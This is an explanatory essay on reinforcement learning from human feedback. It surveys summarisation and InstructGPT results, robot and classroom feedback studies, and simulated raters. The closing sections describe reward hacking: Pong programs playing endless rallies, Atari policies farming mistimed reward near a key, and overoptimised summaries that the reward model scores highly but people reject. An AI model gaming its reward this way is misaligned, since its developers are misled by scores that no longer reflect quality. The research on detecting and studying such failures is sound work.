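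OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* also compares the new summaries with the short ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 6.7 billion parameters 70 percent of the time. However, raters tended to like longer summaries, and the model had learned to write summaries as long as it was allowed to. After the researchers adjusted for length, the figure fell to 65 percent, so length explains about a quarter of the model's advantage over an even split.

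A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate Reddit users' summaries. The training carried over to news articles, even though the models had received no feedback on news and the articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and written in a different style. Raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries above the human-written references, after an adjustment for length.

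Neither set of reference summaries was the best that people can write, so beating them doesn't mean the model had reached human level. Raters gave its Reddit summaries a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time. Optimising too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

This took far more human effort than the robot experiments. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour so they had no reason to rush. The researchers trained the contractors, built an interface for them, answered questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls. They also read many summaries themselves to work out what they meant by quality, and kept checking how often the contractors agreed with them. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

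The imitation models in OpenAI's study learned from summaries written by Reddit users. For cost reasons, OpenAI didn't try training one on excellent summaries collected with a budget similar to the one for human feedback. The advantage of human feedback may therefore come partly from using careful, paid work instead of free text from the internet.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT applied the same approach to almost anything that customers might ask a language model to do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained to continue text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors and used three sets of prompts:

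- about 13,000 for which contractors wrote example answers
- about 33,000 for which contractors ranked several answers from the model
- about 31,000 that needed no human work, because the reward model scored the answers

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. A contractor usually ranked four to nine answers at once. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings would give between 198,000 and about 1.2 million comparisons. These are less informative than the same number of separate comparisons, because one person's opinions about one prompt are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping each prompt's pairs together.

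Ranking long answers also takes more time than choosing between clips. At an assumed five minutes each, 33,000 rankings would take 2,750 hours (nearly 70 for each contractor), compared with five hours for an Atari game.

The contractors then judged the results on prompts from customers whose data the researchers hadn't used in training. All the models in this table had 175 billion parameters:

| InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
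|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples added to the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on the contractors' example answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The third row is the most informative about preference ratings because both models had learned from the example answers, but only InstructGPT was then trained with the reward model. It won nearly three-quarters of the comparisons, so the rankings had added something that the examples hadn't. As with the summaries, this doesn't show what spending the same money on more contractor-written examples would have achieved.

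The FLAN and T0 datasets offer an indirect comparison with automatic scoring, because they consist largely of tasks that a computer can mark easily, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. According to Ouyang and colleagues, such tasks made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A developer who trains only on tasks that are easy to mark will miss much of what people use the model for. The comparison is only indirect because the FLAN and T0 models learned by imitating answers, not from an automatic reward.

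Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, developers would gain more by spending on human feedback than on larger models.

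The raters who judged the models had also produced the training data, so the models might have learned those raters' tastes. To check this, the researchers hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In another test, reward models predicted 72 percent of the choices of raters they had trained on and 70 percent of the choices of new ones. Raters agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the reward models had little room to do better.

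Some of the improvements went beyond style. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up in 41 percent of its answers and InstructGPT in 21 percent. InstructGPT also produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but there was no difference without that request. It was no less biased than GPT-3. It was better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when a user asked for toxic text.

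Training on ratings also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training recovered most of the lost performance. InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to tell.

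### Human preference data in 2026

These models are now several generations old. Lambert, in the November 2026 version of his book, still calls RLHF a crucial tool for building the latest systems, but he describes how the field has grown from it into a broader set of methods, including verifiable rewards, for training a model after it has learned to predict text. The lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes RLHF's effect on ChatGPT mostly in terms of format and style. The answers became direct, conversational and concise, and people could use the product every day.

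It is hard to say how much human rating goes into current models. According to Lambert, no open model in 2026 comes with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. The largest recent public collections of human preferences used for released models come from the chip company NVIDIA. Many new teams avoid collecting human judgments by using another AI model's judgments or someone else's reward model. An outsider therefore can't repeat the InstructGPT calculation for today's leading models, and a model "trained on preferences" may have learned from few or no new human judgments.

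### Working next to the robot

Human feedback is well suited to robots that share a space with people, since only the people can say whether they feel safe. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for studies in which real people gave feedback to a robot and the researchers measured the effects on both the people and the robot. They found 199 records from 2020 to 2025, and 20 publications met their criteria.

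Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants weren't representative of the people who would work with the robots. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt. The review also found that human feedback alone doesn't usually train a robot well enough. Researchers often train it in simulation first, sometimes with simulated feedback, and then use human judgments to adjust the result, whereas Hopper learned its backflip from human feedback starting with random movements.

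Coroiu and colleagues then ran an experiment on when to ask for feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted objects into crates while a robot delivered and collected the crates. The robot sometimes crossed the paths of two other robots. In a small window, people answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs up or down. For 21 people, the window opened after every third crate the robot took away. The other 23 opened it whenever they liked.

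| | System asks | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |

The group that the system prompted gave 76 percent more answers than the group that chose when to answer, and reported no clear increase in mental workload. But the prompted answers were less informative. In a questionnaire afterwards, people rated how safe they had felt, and their thumbs ratings matched these scores much better in the group that chose when to answer. There was also weak evidence that this group's answers tracked how close the robot had come to hitting them. People who choose when to answer can respond as soon as they feel uneasy, whereas a scheduled question may come too late.

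The schedule may not be the only cause. The prompts came just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a good mood. The robots also stopped automatically at one metre, so the distance was always "sufficient" to avoid a collision. The participants were staff at the German research institute that ran the study. The researchers left out four other people who never gave feedback. If those four were free to choose when to answer, their silence suggests that some people won't bother to give feedback when the timing is left to them.

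Ordinary navigation software controlled the robots throughout, so they learned nothing from these answers. The experiment is about the quality of the data. It is still unknown whether five well-timed answers would train a better policy than nine scheduled ones.

### Six questions for a delivery robot

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to get more information from each answer by generating the situations it asks about. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. For a delivery robot, these are the length of the route and the distances travelled on paved paths, grass, asphalt and concrete, so there are five weights to find.

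The method keeps a large set of possible weights, each with a probability. For every question, it takes several very different candidates from this set and works out the best route under each of them. It then picks the pair of routes whose comparison would tell it the most, which it measures as

information gained = H(w) − average H(w) after the answer

where w stands for the weights and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four candidates are equally likely, H is 2 bits. A question on which two candidates favour one route and two favour the other cuts this to 1 bit. If all four favour the same route, the answer is worth nothing.

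It also changes the imagined surroundings, such as by turning a grass path into gravel, to find a setting in which the candidates disagree more. This avoids the common problem that comparing routes can't show how much a person minds grass if every route in the neighbourhood avoids it.

Tung and colleagues tested the method with 25 people on the delivery task and on a task in which a robot arm carries coffee across a cluttered table. Each person answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One rival suggested random routes in random surroundings. The other, modelled on the approach of Christiano and colleagues, used routes based on its current best guess. The researchers then measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

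| Median result | CRED | Random routes | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Most of the accuracy differences were statistically significant, but the difference between CRED and random routes on the coffee task wasn't. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier, probably because its routes differed in ways that mattered.

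The six answers in Tung and colleagues' study aren't directly comparable to the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used, because the tasks were different. Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network that had to learn which aspects of a movement mattered, while Tung and colleagues chose the features by hand, so people only had to help set four or five weights. They also told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, and wrote the true reward to match. Their study compared ways of asking questions. It didn't test programmers writing the weights directly, so it doesn't show whether answering six comparisons is quicker or more accurate than writing them by hand.

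### Simulated raters

Much of the research on learning from judgments uses simulated raters, which are programs that stand in for people. Rose, White and colleagues used only simulated ratings to tune their method, and the widest comparison of feedback types, by Metz and colleagues, was entirely simulated. Christiano and colleagues also used simulated raters when they removed parts of their system to test which ones mattered. Simulated raters are popular because they are free, instant and tireless, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times, whereas Christiano and colleagues managed one run per task with human raters.

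Based on these results, a developer might need up to twice as many human comparisons as simulated ones on the robot tasks, and about two thirds more on many of the Atari games. These are only rules of thumb because they come from single runs.

However, no single correction would have worked for all the tasks. The simulated rater did worse than people on Ant and Enduro but better on Q\*bert, so a simulation would not have shown either the advantages of human judgment or its one clear failure.

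Similarly, in the CRED study, random routes in random surroundings did about as well as CRED on the delivery task when the users were simulated. These routes didn't have to reach the goal, so they varied more and in theory revealed more about a user's preferences. Real people found them harder to choose between, and the learned reward was less accurate than CRED's. This may be partly because real people answered only six questions, while the simulated users answered more. But simulated users can compare a confusing pair of routes as easily as a clear one, so testing with them doesn't show whether the questions are too hard for people.

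Simulated raters are usually designed to judge by partial return, as the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that people's choices often fit regret better. An algorithm may therefore look more accurate in simulation than it would be with human raters.

Simulated raters need a hand-written reward function to generate preferences, so researchers can use them for running and Pong, but not for an elegant backflip or a helpful answer, where human judgments are most needed.

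## Does rating a model teach people how machines learn?

A person might come to understand how training works by judging a program's behaviour and watching it change. A simulated rater can also supply judgments, but it gains nothing from giving them.

A person can know what a program has learned without knowing how it learns. After watching a robot for ten minutes, they may know that it can find the exit but still hits the wall, which is enough to decide what to correct next. Someone who understands training could also predict what the robot would do if people began to praise it for something else. The hope is that raters gain this understanding by rating.

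### Should the teacher understand the learner?

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a model through repeated feedback. *An Augmented Reality Platform for Introducing Reinforcement Learning to K-12 Students* (Zhang, Akai-Nettey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind designed for schools. A LEGO robot moves around a grid of nine squares, looking for a treasure and then the exit. It automatically receives a reward of 20 for the treasure, 30 for the exit, −10 for hitting a wall and −1 for an ordinary step. On a phone or tablet, students see the real grid with coloured arrows drawn over it. Each arrow represents a possible move and turns greener as the robot's estimate of that move's value rises and redder as it falls.

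Students can also take over part of the training. They use a slider to replace the automatic reward for the robot's last move with their own, then turn the robot towards the square it should try next. Zhang and colleagues expected this to help students understand how training uses human input. The activity suits that aim about as well as any could, since a student judges a single move and can look for the effect on a single arrow. But the paper describes a design and reports no results.

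Research on machine teaching aims to let people who know a task well train a model even if they know nothing about machine learning. Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022), in *Human-AI Interaction Design in Machine Teaching*, adopt the view that a good interface makes knowledge of the underlying algorithm unnecessary. They cite one study in which machine learning experts were no better at teaching models than other participants, and another in which training videos of three to five minutes brought newcomers up to the level of experts. They want the interface to show people what the model currently gets wrong, but only so that people can correct it. If they are right, a person can train a model well without learning much about how training works.

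### Three ways to take part

Educational projects often invite people to "train an AI", but what people actually do varies a lot:

| Activity | What the person does | What the person might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs | Judges behaviour after it has happened | How judgments change later behaviour |
| Setting rewards | Chooses the numbers before training starts | How a reward function leads to behaviour, wanted or not |
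| Playing the model | Acts, and gets a score in return | How little information a score contains |

Evidence about one of these activities is weak evidence about the others. A child who plays the part of the model doesn't judge anything, and a child who sets the rewards for a game may learn that the numbers matter but never has to think about how a reward model turns "this one is better" into a number.

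Only a few small classroom studies have had students do something close to rating a model. Zhang, Willner-Giwerc and colleagues (2021), in *An Interactive Robot Platform for Introducing Reinforcement Learning to K-12 Students*, taught six high-school students with LEGO robots and a web page, in remote sessions on three Friday afternoons. From the students' discussions and answers to questions, the researchers concluded that the students understood the key concepts and the value of human input in training. Zhang, Lavigne and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Reinforcement Learning to K-12 Students with Robots and Augmented Reality*, had 14 high-school students design robots and train them for various tasks. They too judged learning from what the students did and said, and reported that the students understood both general ideas about AI and specific terms. The results from these 20 students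 are encouraging, but both courses combined several activities, so the results can't show whether giving feedback taught the students anything that the rest of the course didn't.

The evidence on setting rewards comes from a larger group, the 71 middle-school students in *TrainYourSnakeAI* (Hinojosa, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), who chose the settings with which a program learned to play the video game Snake. Of the 50 who hadn't known about reinforcement learning before, 30 could describe it adequately after the short activity. However, the researchers also introduced the ideas to the students, so some of the 30 may have been repeating the introduction.

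Children may be able to learn about reinforcement learning without choosing the rewards. In *ARtonomous* (Dietz, Tarrow and colleagues, 2022), children aged 11 to 14 trained a virtual car on an iPad, using a built-in reward. They drew tracks, decided which ones the car should practise on and for how many attempts, and replayed its earlier attempts to see where it had gone wrong. Dietz and colleagues report that the children developed an understanding of reinforcement learning. Watching a program improve and deciding what it should practise may therefore account for much of the learning that people attribute to rating.

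Other courses have the same measurement problem. In *Balancing Act*, Burman, Coney and colleagues (2025) taught students aged 13 to 16 using a LEGO car and a simulated robot that balances a ball on a beam. They found, based on the students' reflections after the activities, that the students understood the basic concepts. *Teaching Reinforcement Learning and Humanoid Robotics to High-School Students* (2026) presents a curriculum that experts have validated, but their approval doesn't show what students learn from it.

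### Hot chocolate and marshmallows

In the best-controlled of these classroom studies, pupils play the role of the model. In Jumpy, a computer game by Vielsack, Landman and Kohn (2026), two pupils each steer a cup of hot chocolate across platforms towards a flag. They know which keys to press, but nobody explains the scoring. They have to work out that marshmallows of their own colour add 10 points, marshmallows of the other colour add 5, and each move takes away 1. A marshmallow of the other colour that takes six extra moves to reach therefore lowers their score by a point.

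The game has five stages. The pupils explore, work out the score, then agree on a strategy and improve it using a record of their best and latest attempts. They next adapt it to new levels, and finally play all the levels without talking. After each stage, a teacher compares what they did with what a learning program does. Vielsack and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because children reason about the game and change their whole plan at once, while a program adjusts its policy gradually.

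The researchers tested Jumpy on the sixth-year pupils of an Austrian school, 129 children aged 11 to 12. Three groups played it in an 80-minute workshop. Five other groups had a workshop on programming or robotics and played Jumpy later in the day, after the test. Because of absences, missing consent and questionnaires that the researchers couldn't match, the results cover 38 children who had played before the test and 64 who hadn't.

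The children rated how well they knew nine terms, from "never heard" to "know very well". Familiarity with "reward function", "agent" and "reinforcement learning" rose significantly more among those who had played. There was no such difference for broader terms such as "algorithm" and "neural network", which suggests that the children weren't just giving every term a higher rating.

But this test measured how familiar the words felt. A child who has just spent 80 minutes hearing about reward functions will probably claim to know the term, whether or not the game helped. The other workshops had nothing to do with AI, so the study can't separate the effect of playing from the effect of the teacher's explanations. The questions about attitudes are even harder to interpret, because the two groups' answers already differed before the workshops. Children who had played moved towards disagreeing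 that machines learn the same way humans do, which is reassuring because the activity asks them to learn like a machine. Their answers about whether an AI that solves a task must understand it also changed, so Vielsack and colleagues concluded that lessons need to cover more of the differences between AI and people.

### Playing a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM*, by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), applies the same idea to adults and language models. The researchers built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. It has nine tasks, three for each stage of training:

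- In pretraining, participants choose the next word in a text, with the probability of each option on display. A right answer lowers a number called the loss.
- In training on example answers, they imitate a demonstration, even a bad one. One demonstration suggests that New York was once the capital of the United States. When the tutorial then asks for the capital, the "correct" answer is New York.
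- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they see two responses along with a reward model's ranking of them, and pick the one that it ranks higher.

In the last stage, participants follow an existing ranking instead of expressing their own preferences. This puts them in the position of the policy, even though the stage sounds like rating. The tutorial only let participants act as the AI, yet one praised it for showing people their part in training AI.

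Fan and colleagues recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 274. In this group, 141 used LLMimic and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. They then rated themselves from 1 to 7 on ten statements about AI. The average total was 55.2 out of 70 in the LLMimic group and 51.4 in the video group. The difference was statistically significant but came to less than 0.4 points per statement.

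The biggest gap was in how well people said they could explain how AI is trained, where the LLMimic group averaged 5.51 against 4.41, as one would hope from a tutorial on training. But the group also rated itself higher on choosing tools to program an AI (4.85 against 4.10), and none of the nine tasks involved programming, so some of the improvement is probably greater confidence. The group also did better on two multiple-choice questions with right answers. These were about what language models can do, such as whether they are reliable sources of fact, and not about how training produces that behaviour.

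Next, each person talked to a chatbot that tried to influence a decision. The money was imaginary. The table shows how many people did what the chatbot wanted:

| What the chatbot wanted | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no particular reason | 32% | 26% |
| A booking at a hotel it was promoting | 60% | 45% |
| All three together | 59% | 48% |

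After adjusting for education, experience with AI and other differences, Fan and colleagues found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent. The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, which is a different measure because odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded. The 42 percent estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 4 to 65 percent, and none of the three scenarios showed a significant difference by itself. Participants became more resistant to the charity as well as to the chatbot that asked for money for nothing. The researchers call this a possible limitation, since some persuasion is good for people.

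Fan and colleagues found no evidence that understanding training makes people harder to manipulate. People with higher literacy scores were no less likely to give in, so the rise in scores doesn't explain the fall in persuasion. A simpler explanation may be that four of the nine tasks were about persuasion or manipulation, including how a model can tailor a message to one person. These tasks in effect warned participants about manipulation, while the video taught them history.

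The study also cannot show what the feedback stage contributed, because everyone in the LLMimic group completed all three stages. It provides good evidence that a short tutorial can make adults feel better informed about AI, but almost no evidence about the effect of rating.

### What people see when a robot learns

Rating can teach people about training only if they draw the right conclusions from what they watch. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can You See How I Learn?* by showing people videos of programs learning and asking them what was happening.

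They first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some background in reinforcement learning. The program was learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes. One person explained its success by saying that "he knows exactly which tiles to not step onto, because he memorized it". Another thought the program wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though safety wasn't part of the reward.

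In the main study, 34 people read a short introduction to reinforcement learning and then watched two simulated robots. One cleaned a room without breaking the vases, and the other pushed medicine across a table to a patient. Each robot appeared in three clips, from early, middle and late in its training. People were good at telling how much the robots had learned. They noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the medicine robot later, which matched the rewards the robots had earned.

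Their explanations of how the robots learned were more mixed. Many were roughly right, saying that the robot learned by trial and error or from positive and negative feedback. Others described it as reasoning, planning and remembering like a person. Only eight of 1,105 statements explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning. That figure overstates people's confusion, since "trial and error" is a fair description in ordinary words. The questions also encouraged human-like answers by asking what goals and knowledge the robot had. Still, the results suggest that people can follow a program's progress closely and misunderstand what causes it.

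The observers in this study couldn't give feedback. When people can, they tend to use it to communicate. Hilpert and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Ho and others in which people used rewards and punishments to show what they wanted, as they might with a child. A reinforcement learning program, however, only adds up the numbers. If the praise for a step towards the goal outweighs the punishment for a step away, the program can go back and forth forever, as in Knox's grid example. Trainers in such experiments often created these loops unintentionally.

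### Teaching a dog to go home

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, came closer to testing whether rating a model teaches people how machines learn. They recruited 791 people online to train a simulated dog by reward and punishment. The dog moves along a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. It starts on the tile next to home and has to learn to walk right from every tile.

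A dog that goes straight home never visits the other tiles, so it never learns what to do there. The trainer first has to coax it away from home, all the way to the left, and then teach it to come back. An ideal trainer needs 11 steps on average.

For every move from every tile, the dog stores an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow. After a move that earns the reward r, it updates the estimate:

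new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (r + γ × best Q on the next tile)

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the trainer punishes a move with −1. The old estimate was 0, α is 0.5, and the estimated value of the dog's best move on the next tile is 2.

| Discount factor | New estimate for the punished move |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 × (−1 + 1.8) = 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 × (−1 + 0.2) = −0.4 |

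With the higher discount factor, the dog assigns the move a higher value after the punishment than before, because the move leads to a state with high expected reward. This would baffle a trainer who expects punishment to work as it does on a pet.

Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal trainer, who knows exactly how the dog learns, can teach all these dogs equally fast, so any difference in how well people taught them must come from the people. Participants did fairly well with dogs that learned quickly and gave little weight to future rewards, though they still taught more slowly than the ideal trainer. This fits the idea that people expect each reward to take effect immediately and to affect only the action it follows. TAMER, the method Knox and Stone tested with Tetris, is designed around the same expectation.

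The researchers also showed some participants, in real time, how each possible reward or punishment would change the dog's estimates. This helped only weakly, which suggests that seeing the effect of one's feedback isn't enough to teach people how the dog learns. However, the experiment measured how well people taught, not what they understood, so some may have grasped the rule and still found it hard to plan the detour to the left. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a better display will solve the problem.

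### Teaching well without understanding

Teaching skill and understanding can also diverge in the other direction. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to sudoku. People taught by example rather than by rating. They put down three tokens, and the robot learned from what the tokens had in common or how they differed. Three blue tokens, for instance, taught it the concept "blue".

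Participants also typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot couldn't read this text. For a third of them, a language model compared the stated intention with what the robot had learned, and their feedback depended on how well the two matched. Someone who meant to teach "large" but put down three small tokens would get a bad score. Another third were told only whether the robot had learned anything, and the rest got neither kind of feedback.

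| Feedback | Share of the maximum teaching score | "I have a correct mental model" of how the robot learns (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person's intention | 81% | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73% | 2.24 |
| None | 68% | 2.28 |

People whose feedback took account of their intentions taught the robot more, though their lead over the group with simpler feedback was only just significant. They didn't feel they understood the robot any better. Richter and colleagues interpret the faster teaching as a sign of better understanding, but acknowledge that they found no improvement in people's explicit understanding of how the robot learned. All three groups were very frustrated, rating their frustration above 4 out of 5 on average. The feedback may have helped people avoid bad examples without showing them why the examples were bad.

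The same is true of paid raters on a larger scale. The contractors who trained robots and Atari players for Christiano and colleagues in 2017 did well on most tasks without understanding the algorithm. Instruction can change how raters judge, as when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate regret, but that instruction didn't teach them how training uses their judgments.

Most raters also have little chance to learn from the results. Many finish before the training begins. Anthropic's workers did see new versions of the model, but each version depended on many thousands of comparisons by many people, so no worker could tell what their own choices had changed. The backflip is much stronger evidence that rating can teach people how machines learn, because the robot visibly improved within an hour. But its raters were on the team that built the system, so they had little left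 to learn about how it worked.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive study would need beginners, a program that changes visibly within an hour, and a test with right answers. Hopper's backflip would do. Everyone would read the same page about reinforcement learning and spend the same time on the task, and the researchers would assign people at random to one of four groups:

| Group | Rates clips? | Watches |
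|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A robot that learns from their own ratings |
| B | Yes | A robot that learns from another person's ratings |
| C | No | A robot that learns from another person's ratings |
| D | No | Nothing, but reads a longer explanation |

Further groups could set the rewards or play the robot's part.

Afterwards, everyone would predict what a machine might do in a new task. For example, if raters always preferred clips in which a robot jumped high, but it also leaned left in all of those clips, it might learn to lean left. If a program gets 1 point for each step towards the goal and loses 0.5 for each step back, it might walk back and forth. People who only feel more familiar with the terms would get these predictions wrong. A second test some weeks later would show whether the understanding lasts.

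A study with about 65 people in each group, or 260 altogether, would be manageable and would have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That is a little smaller than the difference LLMimic made to self-rated literacy. The comparison between groups A and B matters most. If they did equally well, seeing the effect of one's own judgments would add little. If group C did as well as both, schools could get the same benefit by showing students a video of a robot learning.

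## Can a model exploit a reward learned from ratings?

A policy can exploit a learned reward much as the CoastRunners boat exploited a written one, even if the raters make no mistakes. The reward model is a proxy trained on ratings of behaviour the policy has already produced, but it must also score behaviour that nobody has rated. Its scores are usually accurate when the new behaviour resembles the old, but otherwise they are little more than guesses. Guesses that are too high do more damage than guesses that are too low, because training steers the policy towards whatever scores best.

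### Endless rallies in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. When Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play it, they tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. Their simulated rater answered every comparison correctly, but some of the programs still learned to avoid losing points without learning to win them. These programs played rallies that repeated the same sequence of events forever.

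According to the researchers, the policy's behaviour changed after the comparisons stopped, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A program that moves at random usually misses the ball, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing is bad, but it learns little about scoring. An endless rally contains no misses, so the reward model rates it highly.

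If raters keep comparing clips throughout training, some of the clips show the rallies. A rater who sees a rally next to a winning shot picks the winning shot, and the reward model learns to value scoring above keeping the ball in play. Programs trained this way played Pong about as well as those trained on the game's score. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue while the policy learns.

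### Adding demonstrations

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried to fix two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. A policy that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, and a person comparing clips conveys only a few hundred bits an hour. So an expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The policy learned to imitate these recordings, then trained on a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons.

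The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons per game: 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps. A simulated rater answered most of them. In some runs the system also created extra comparisons by assuming that a clip from the expert was better than one of the program's early clips. The table shows the average scores from those runs, next to the expert's own and those of a program that learned from the same recordings and the game's score:

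| Game | Expert | Recordings and learned reward | Recordings and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

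With feedback on less than 1 percent of the program's experience, the learned reward did better than the game's score in Pong and Private Eye and worse in the other seven games. Its worst result was in Seaquest, where the program never learned to surface its submarine. One reason is that comparisons don't show how much more some achievements are worth than others.

Recordings and comparisons together beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. The recordings mattered most in games where rewards are hard to find. Programs trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the recordings held the program back.

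Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with human contractors. The contractors' comparisons worked better than simulated ones in Beamrider and about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The reward models for those three games failed partly because the contractors wanted something different from what the game rewards. In Breakout and Pong, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the program became passive.

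### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best simulated-rater run in each game, stopped training it, and used it to train a new program from scratch. The new programs did not do significantly better in any game, even though a fully trained reward model should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score collapsed.

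These reward models' predictions matched the game's score well across 1,000 steps but less well across 25. The researchers think this let programs exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. For example, a reward model might give some of the credit for collecting a key to the steps just before the program reaches it. A program that takes the key and moves on would still get roughly the right total, but one that repeatedly approaches the key and backs away could collect that credit indefinitely.

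The first program had trained on the same reward model without lasting trouble, probably because new comparisons kept correcting the reward model in the situations that program reached. In some ordinary runs, especially when the judgments contained errors, the researchers saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. This is strong evidence for continued feedback in Atari games, where a bad strategy is usually visible in a short clip.

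### Summaries nobody would choose

Overoptimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested for this with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the technical paper on OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They trained a range of policies on an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written.

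A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, the predicted scores kept rising but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

One policy, overoptimised against a reward model, summarised a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a rude plea for help. The policy's summary of a post about a broken fridge said the landlord was "stubbornly" postponing the repair, and ended with a similar plea. No careful rater would choose these over an ordinary summary. The reward model gave them high scores, presumably because it had learned from comparisons that contained nothing like them.

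When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score on ROUGE, the existing scoring formula, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes a great many human judgments. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They used its scores on 100,000 pairs of responses to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

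They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. In both cases they measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. These formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

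Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

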